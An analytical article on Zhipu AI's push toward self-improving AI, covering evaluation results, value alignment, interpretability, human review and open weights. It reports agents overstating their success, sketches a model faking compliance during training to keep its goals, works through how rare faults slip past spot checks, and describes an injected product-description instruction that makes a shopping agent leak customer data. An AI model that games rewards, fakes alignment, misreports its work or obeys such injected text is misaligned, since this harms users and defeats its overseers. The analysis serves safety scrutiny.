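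Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has a more basic objection to the approach. In a July speech carried by NetEase, he argued that intelligence comes from an internal system of values that drives a being to explore and create, and that passively fitting a model to outside data does not produce it. He was criticising the general reliance on big data and big models, not Tang, but the argument also applies to agents, because an agent that pursues a reward people chose would still lack values of its own.

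Tang can accept that description and keep his definition of AGI, which depends on what a system can discover, not why it tries. Someone who shares Zhu's view would reject even a new theory of physics as proof of intelligence if people had supplied all the motivation. The objection is more damaging if a machine needs its own curiosity to find such a theory, and Zhipu's work on its servers can't settle whether it does.

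### Learning after release

A deployed model with fixed parameters gains no lasting skill from its work, whereas an engineer who spends a week on a difficult fault is usually quicker to find the next one. The model can keep notes, as Zhipu's agent did when it extracted optimisation techniques from other projects, and its work can help train a later model. In May, Tang's answer to this limitation was to release models frequently.

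Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, gave an example on the January panel that supports Tang. He said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was retraining on fresh user data every few hours. He saw this as an early sign of self-learning, which he expected to arrive gradually. He also pointed out that the term covers different things, including adapting to one user, learning a company's code and becoming an expert in a new field of science. Frequent retraining works best when many people produce similar data, but a drug-research agent may need to learn from one unexpected result found nowhere else.

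Tang's comments in January make the answer less convincing. He told the panel that repeating the base training and reinforcement learning each time was "just not efficient", and argued for measuring how much intelligence a developer gains for the resources it uses. By May he was relying on frequent updates. The two positions are compatible if each update is small and uses few resources, so the success of his approach depends on achieving that.

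Tang's other remedy, a longer context window, drew mixed views at the January summit. In a talk, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI argued that stronger agents would come from using training data more efficiently and handling longer contexts, and said that his company's Kimi K2 model could make two to three hundred tool calls in a row, according to ChinaTalk. On the panel, Lin said that a longer context often makes models "dumber", and Yang Qiang had found in early experiments that too much memory could interfere with reasoning.

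Other Chinese researchers still treat continual learning as an open problem. Wang Zhongyuan, head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has said that the real issues behind fashionable terms like RSI are old ones, such as continual and real-time learning. Zhang Muhan of Peking University has founded a company to build models that update their parameters after release. If Tang is right about frequent updates, much of this work on continual learning is unnecessary for practical purposes.

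### The charge of hype

Zhou thinks the excitement about RSI is partly hype, encouraged by investors and famous research teams. He told 钛媒体 that researchers he knew at Google and large Chinese companies had seen little change in their daily work and were still cleaning data and building training environments. He also complained that the term has no agreed meaning. The broadest sense includes an agent that edits its own instructions, while the narrowest covers only an AI that changes its training code or trains its successor. He places a model that helps produce data, environments or code for the next generation between the two. The September result is closest to this middle case, although the code ran a finished model instead of training a new one.

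Some of the people who object to loose use of the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) are trying to build it themselves. Chen Yongchao, a Tsinghua assistant professor with an RSI start-up, says that automation is not RSI and that the standard should be a human researcher's taste, judgement and spirit of exploration. Tian Yuandong, a co-founder of the American company Recursive Superintelligence, thinks real RSI must also find new research ideas, test them and keep the cycle going. He says people still control most of those steps. Both have an interest in presenting their goal as more ambitious than ordinary automation, but their standard is close to Tang's, because he also asks for original knowledge.

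Tian raises another problem for Tang's expectation that the fastest developer will pull ahead. Progress may follow a series of S-curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels off. A loop that makes one method more efficient could plateau, and developers would then need a new idea.

On the January panel, Yao asked what task would convince people that a system had learned by itself, and suggested a consistently profitable trading system or the solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve. Tang's relativity test is a similar answer, but it is too far off to measure monthly progress, so researchers have tried smaller tests of invention.

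### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. This choice suits Tang's case well because he expects future models to improve their own training.

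The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their success in their write-ups. That matters for Tang because he regards self-judgement as the tipping point for autonomous systems. A group of agents that relies on its own exaggerated reports could spend months building on a method that barely works.

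The experiment covers only one invention, and a model might do better on another. Two newer models did better on this one, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention. Still, the task is much closer to self-evolution than Zhipu's server work was. The agents had a goal and a way to measure progress, but they had to find the idea themselves.

Other evidence still suggests that AI is speeding up research. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, completing most of a task from a high-level goal while people supervised and made the final decisions. Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous. In mid-August, OpenAI's researchers used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, though this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved.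 In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly gaining abilities useful for AI research, and that these were becoming harder to measure. InnovationEval's October scores may therefore soon be out of date.

The findings are compatible. If agents take over coding and experiments, a researcher can test many more ideas in a month, and models can improve faster even if every good idea still comes from a person. Tang's plan gains a lot from this help, but full self-training also requires agents to supply good ideas.

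Ordinary office work provides a further check, because it often lacks the clear tests that software has. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. Tang's "fully automated company" would need agents to do such work reliably with nobody correcting them.

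### When feedback is slow

Zhou agrees with Tang that self-improving systems need dense feedback, which he thinks is fairly easy to provide inside a computer but much harder in a laboratory, where experiments take time and equipment behaves unexpectedly. In one demonstration, Claude operated liquid-handling equipment and adjusted the flow to make it more accurate, but had trouble recognising errors caused by air bubbles. Zhou guessed that it might take five years before AI could reliably complete a whole cycle of physical research.

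Lin made a similar point in January. He said agents might solve most on-screen tasks within the year, but drug discovery needs robots to carry out real experiments, and people still did much of that work by hand. The new cancer drug in Tang's July letter would face this problem. Zhipu could check its data-transfer fix by measuring the overhead again, while a drug trial can take years.

Zhou also gave an example that supports Tang's case. In earlier work on alloys, an AI system suggested adding an element that researchers considered unpromising from experience, because they had rarely explored that part of the search space. The suggestion led to the best-performing material known at the time. Although people had chosen the problem and the measure of success, the system suggested an option they would not have tried.

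## What Tang Jie says about autonomy and safety

People chose the goal both in the alloy search and when Zhipu's agent sped up GLM-5.3-Flash. Tang expects later agents to direct themselves, and in his July letter to staff he explains how he hopes to keep them safe. Safety governance is the fourth of the "engines" that Zhipu plans to fund over two years, after long tasks, groups of agents and self-training, and he calls it the one he most wants to stress. There is little doubt that the letter is authentic, since Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, quotes from a copy that the South China Morning Post saw.

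Tang's sense of urgency in the letter comes partly from a leading foreign model. He writes that its developer held back the full release because of the risks, and that the developer's chief warned that AI would reshape the global balance of power. He names neither the model nor the developer, but he probably means Claude Mythos and Anthropic. He concludes that research on superintelligence must advance together with superalignment, the problem of keeping systems more capable than people in line with human intentions. One practical reason he gives is that once a technology can change the course of civilisation, people will allow its use only if it is safe.

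Tang writes that after the three "mountains", AI will begin to learn what "I" means, then touch on human emotions and eventually consciousness. He calls the trend irreversible, but doesn't discuss how a system with a sense of itself might respond to human control.

### Writing values into the model

Tang rejects safety "patches" added from outside, such as a filter that blocks a finished model's dangerous answers. He wants human ethics, social norms and national law written into the model's value function as basic axioms. He says Zhipu has held since its founding that AI must serve human welfare and national strategy.

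A good argument for this is that a filter stops only what its makers thought of, and an agent on a project lasting months will meet situations nobody listed in advance. A model that had learned the reasons behind a rule might still act well in those situations.

Tang doesn't explain how Zhipu would do it. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its present situation onwards:

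V(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *s* is the situation, each *r* is the reward at a later step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The function only adds up rewards, so a developer who wants it to reflect ethics has to build ethics into the rewards. Tang may be using the term more loosely, to mean whatever a model has learned to prefer.

Adding rewards together also lets a gain in one offset a loss in another, which doesn't suit an axiom. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing an order and loses 0.2 for skipping a confirmation that the user should have seen. If skipping it guarantees success, the agent earns 0.8. If the agent asks, and users answer and approve only 70% of the time, it earns 0.7 on average, so training would teach it to skip the confirmation. A real axiom would be a constraint, and the agent would seek the highest reward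 only among plans that never break it.

Training can enforce a constraint only if violations are detectable, and they are much harder to detect in ethics than in code. Tang said in January that the look of a web page still needs a human judge, and a test for whether an agent treated a customer fairly is at least as hard to write. His axioms could also conflict. A law might require a company to hand over messages that an ethical norm would keep private, and he doesn't say which should take priority.

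Tang's plan still depends on controls outside the model, including human review and a secure, isolated sandbox where systems could rewrite their own code. So he is probably objecting to patches as the main defence, not to every outside control. That is better than rejecting all outside controls, because they can still work when training has given a model the wrong values.

### If a model reasons about its training

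Using rewards to teach a model values has another weakness. A capable model might work out that its behaviour during training shapes what it or a later model becomes. It could then act to protect its existing goals, whether good or bad.

Penalizing an agent for skipping confirmations during training should make it skip fewer. But an agent that doesn't care about confirmations and foresees the penalty could ask for them throughout training so that training doesn't change it, then go back to skipping them later. Its developers would see a perfect score and conclude that it had learned to care about confirmations.

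A model might also do this to defend goals it believed its developers wanted. That might even help in some cases, such as when a criminal tries to retrain the model. But developers rarely get values right the first time, and a model that protects its current goals could make their mistakes harder to correct.

The problem could also spread from one model to the next. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu plans to train each generation of GLM in environments that the previous generation built. If the older model has learned a slightly wrong version of its developers' goals, it could build that error into the tasks its successor learns from.

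### Looking inside the model

The letter's largest stated commitment to safety addresses part of this problem. Tang plans to put resources "on the scale of ten billion" into mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's decisions by examining the computations inside it. He doesn't name a currency, but if he means yuan, the sum is about half of what Zhipu set aside for recursive self-improvement (RSI) from its September fundraising. That would be a serious investment, although Tang gives no schedule or required results for it.

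In this kind of research, scientists look for patterns of activity in a model that correspond to particular ideas. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's decision changes. They might investigate why a phone agent stops before a payment. It may have recognised a risk to the user's money, or it may have learned only to stop at buttons containing the word "pay". Either kind of agent would pass a test on familiar apps, but one that relied on the word "pay" could fail on an app that labels the button "confirm".

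Groups of agents are harder to examine in this way. In the society of thousands of agents that Tang wants, one agent might collect customers' phone numbers for a legitimate delivery, and another might find the list and use it for advertising. Examining either model's internal computations would not reveal the whole mistake, because part of it lies in what the agents passed to each other. Zhipu would need to record and check those exchanges as well.

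### Human review at machine speed

Tang described human control most concretely in his September post, where he wrote that people still define the goals, build the environments that give the agent feedback, and review every high-risk change. This was a stronger safeguard than a sandbox alone, because the agent's changes were meant for a system with live users.

The difficult part is deciding which changes are high-risk. The agent traced its slow data transfers to a lock in code several layers away, and an engineer might easily have classed that line as harmless. If the agent classifies the changes itself, the review depends on the judgement it is supposed to check.

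Zhipu's plan for training data relies on lighter supervision. 凤凰网 lists self-play between models, rule checks, running the code, review by other models and human spot checks. If people inspect a random fraction *f* of the examples, and *n* of the examples are bad, the chance that they look at even one bad example is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If people inspected 1% of the examples, they would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad example if there were 100, but only a 10% chance if there were ten. They would also have to recognise the fault. Spot checks can therefore catch common errors fairly well but still miss a rare, serious one.

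Speed makes review harder still. In the letter, Tang hopes that self-rewriting systems will free AI's progress from the physical limits of human engineers, but those limits still apply if people must review every high-risk change. Agents that propose ten times as many such changes would need roughly ten times as much reviewing, unless Zhipu gives the reviewers better tools or takes the easier but more dangerous step of narrowing its definition of high risk.

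In *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, Li (2026) reported on 2 November that Tang sees RSI as a critical path to AGI that could transform research but also create new risks for human oversight. In his July letter, however, Tang gives no test result or warning sign that would make Zhipu slow down. He writes that speed matters most in the era of large models and, near the end, that not reaching the summit is failure. Doing safety research alongside capability research is a weaker commitment than delaying capability research until the safety research is done.

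### Does openness make AI safer?

Tang also writes that real safety comes from building, sharing and supervising AI in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, describes this as reversing the usual security logic. Tang's example is GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released under the MIT licence for anyone to download, run and use commercially.

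Part of his case is about supervision. When a model's weights (its trained parameters) are public, university researchers can study its internal computations, look for hidden faults and repeat the company's safety tests without asking permission. That could help his interpretability programme, since Zhipu's own staff would not have to find every problem. A developer can also get outside scrutiny by giving chosen researchers access to a closed model.

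Tang also writes that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people, or depend on a few rules under which it could be taken away at any time. A hospital or small company with its own copy of GLM-5.2 can keep using it even if Zhipu later decides to withdraw it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair the model when someone finds a fault. Zhipu can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded. If researchers discovered a dangerous weakness in an open model, Zhipu could quickly publish a better version, but anyone with the old one, including criminals, could keep using it.

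Releasing a model's weights strengthens Tang's case for built-in values, because anyone running a private copy can leave out an external filter, while the values from training come with the weights. But the owner can also train the model further, and even a modest amount of training can weaken its refusals, so built-in values offer limited protection against a determined owner.

Tang used searching for software flaws as an example of a long task, and the risk grows as models get better at it. A model that can search for flaws without stopping would help intruders exploit them as well as help a bank's security team repair them. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Tang told Elon Musk on X in June that China would have a model on par with Claude Mythos before the end of the year. Mythos's potential for cyberattacks had already led the White House to create what was in effect a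 system of prior approval for frontier models. If Zhipu built a model that capable and released it the way it released GLM-5.2, no such system could control who ran it.

Tang's argument works best for models that can do only limited harm, because outsiders can find their faults before more capable models arrive. It is much less convincing for a model that can break into computers on its own. Defenders would get the same tool, but many organisations take months to fix known flaws, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't been fixed. The letter sets no level of ability above which Zhipu would withhold the weights.

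### Beijing may decide

The decision may not be Zhipu's alone. Popa notes that shortly before the letter, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced open models. If the limits covered only the strongest models, Zhipu could still release weaker ones worldwide, but Tang wants the most advanced models to be open too.

Limits of this kind would bring his principles into conflict. He wants frontier AI to be open to every developer, but he also wants it to follow national law and serve national strategy. If Beijing told Zhipu to keep a model inside China, little in the letter suggests that he would put openness first.

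China's leaders have their own reasons to care about control. In a speech to the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping asked how people should get along with thinking machines. Commentary on the speech in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes firm human control as a precondition for the Communist Party's plans for AI. In November, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

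The same post's author has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Tang is at least a partial exception, since he was writing about superintelligence and superalignment four months before the *Qiushi* article. His position also resembles the journal's in that he treats the danger as real without proposing to slow down.

### What AutoGLM offers its users

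AutoGLM helps show whether Zhipu's practice matches Tang's words. In December 2025, researchers for the AI Agent Index examined the version that runs on Zhipu's servers. They found no technical guardrails, no published safety evaluations, no outside security testing and no scheme for reporting vulnerabilities. The three research papers they checked, on AutoGLM, ComputerRL and MobileRL, didn't mention risk evaluation. They also found no known incidents.

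"None found" describes what Zhipu had disclosed, and the product is somewhat safer than the list suggests. According to the same entry, AutoGLM needs the user for log-ins, payments and decisions such as whether to publish a blog post. Users can take control of the cloud computer, and can pause or stop the agent at any time. The researchers found no stated approach to containment, but they describe the system as working on sandboxed cloud computers. Evidence of how well these protections work is missing, including how often the agent fails to stop before a payment.

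Between those stops, AutoGLM shows the user a very short record of its actions and none of its reasoning. The Index places AutoGLM at its fourth level of autonomy, where a person mainly approves decisions and the agent asks for help when it gets stuck. AutoGLM also appears to use websites as a person would, without identifying itself, so a restaurant that received a strange booking could not easily tell that software had made it.

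Anyone who runs the open phone model can change the software around it, and those changes may remove the requests for confirmation. The model card restricts use to research and education, but this can't prevent such changes.

Zhipu made wider promises in May 2024, when it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks defining the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Tang's letter has no such stopping rule. Under safety frameworks, the Index lists only a statement of self-discipline principles and a content safety document, both for Zhipu's developer platform. The Index is a catalogue of agents and could have missed a company-wide framework, but on this evidence Zhipu had said much more about its ambitions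 for safety than about the risks it would consider intolerable.

In his letter, Tang is concerned with superintelligence and the misuse of powerful AI. He doesn't mention the everyday hazards of phone agents, such as paying the wrong person or exposing private messages. The AutoGLM team has dealt with these hazards more directly, by moving the agent off the user's own phone and into the cloud.

Hostile instructions are a harder problem, because an agent has to read the screen to do its job. A shop could hide a line in a product description telling any AI agent to send the customer's address and phone number to the seller. If the agent mistook that line for part of its task, stopping at the payment screen would be too late, because it would already have sent the data. In January, Tang imagined an agent that reads posts about Tsinghua on Xiaohongshu around the clock. Such an agent would always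 face this risk, because strangers write almost everything it reads.
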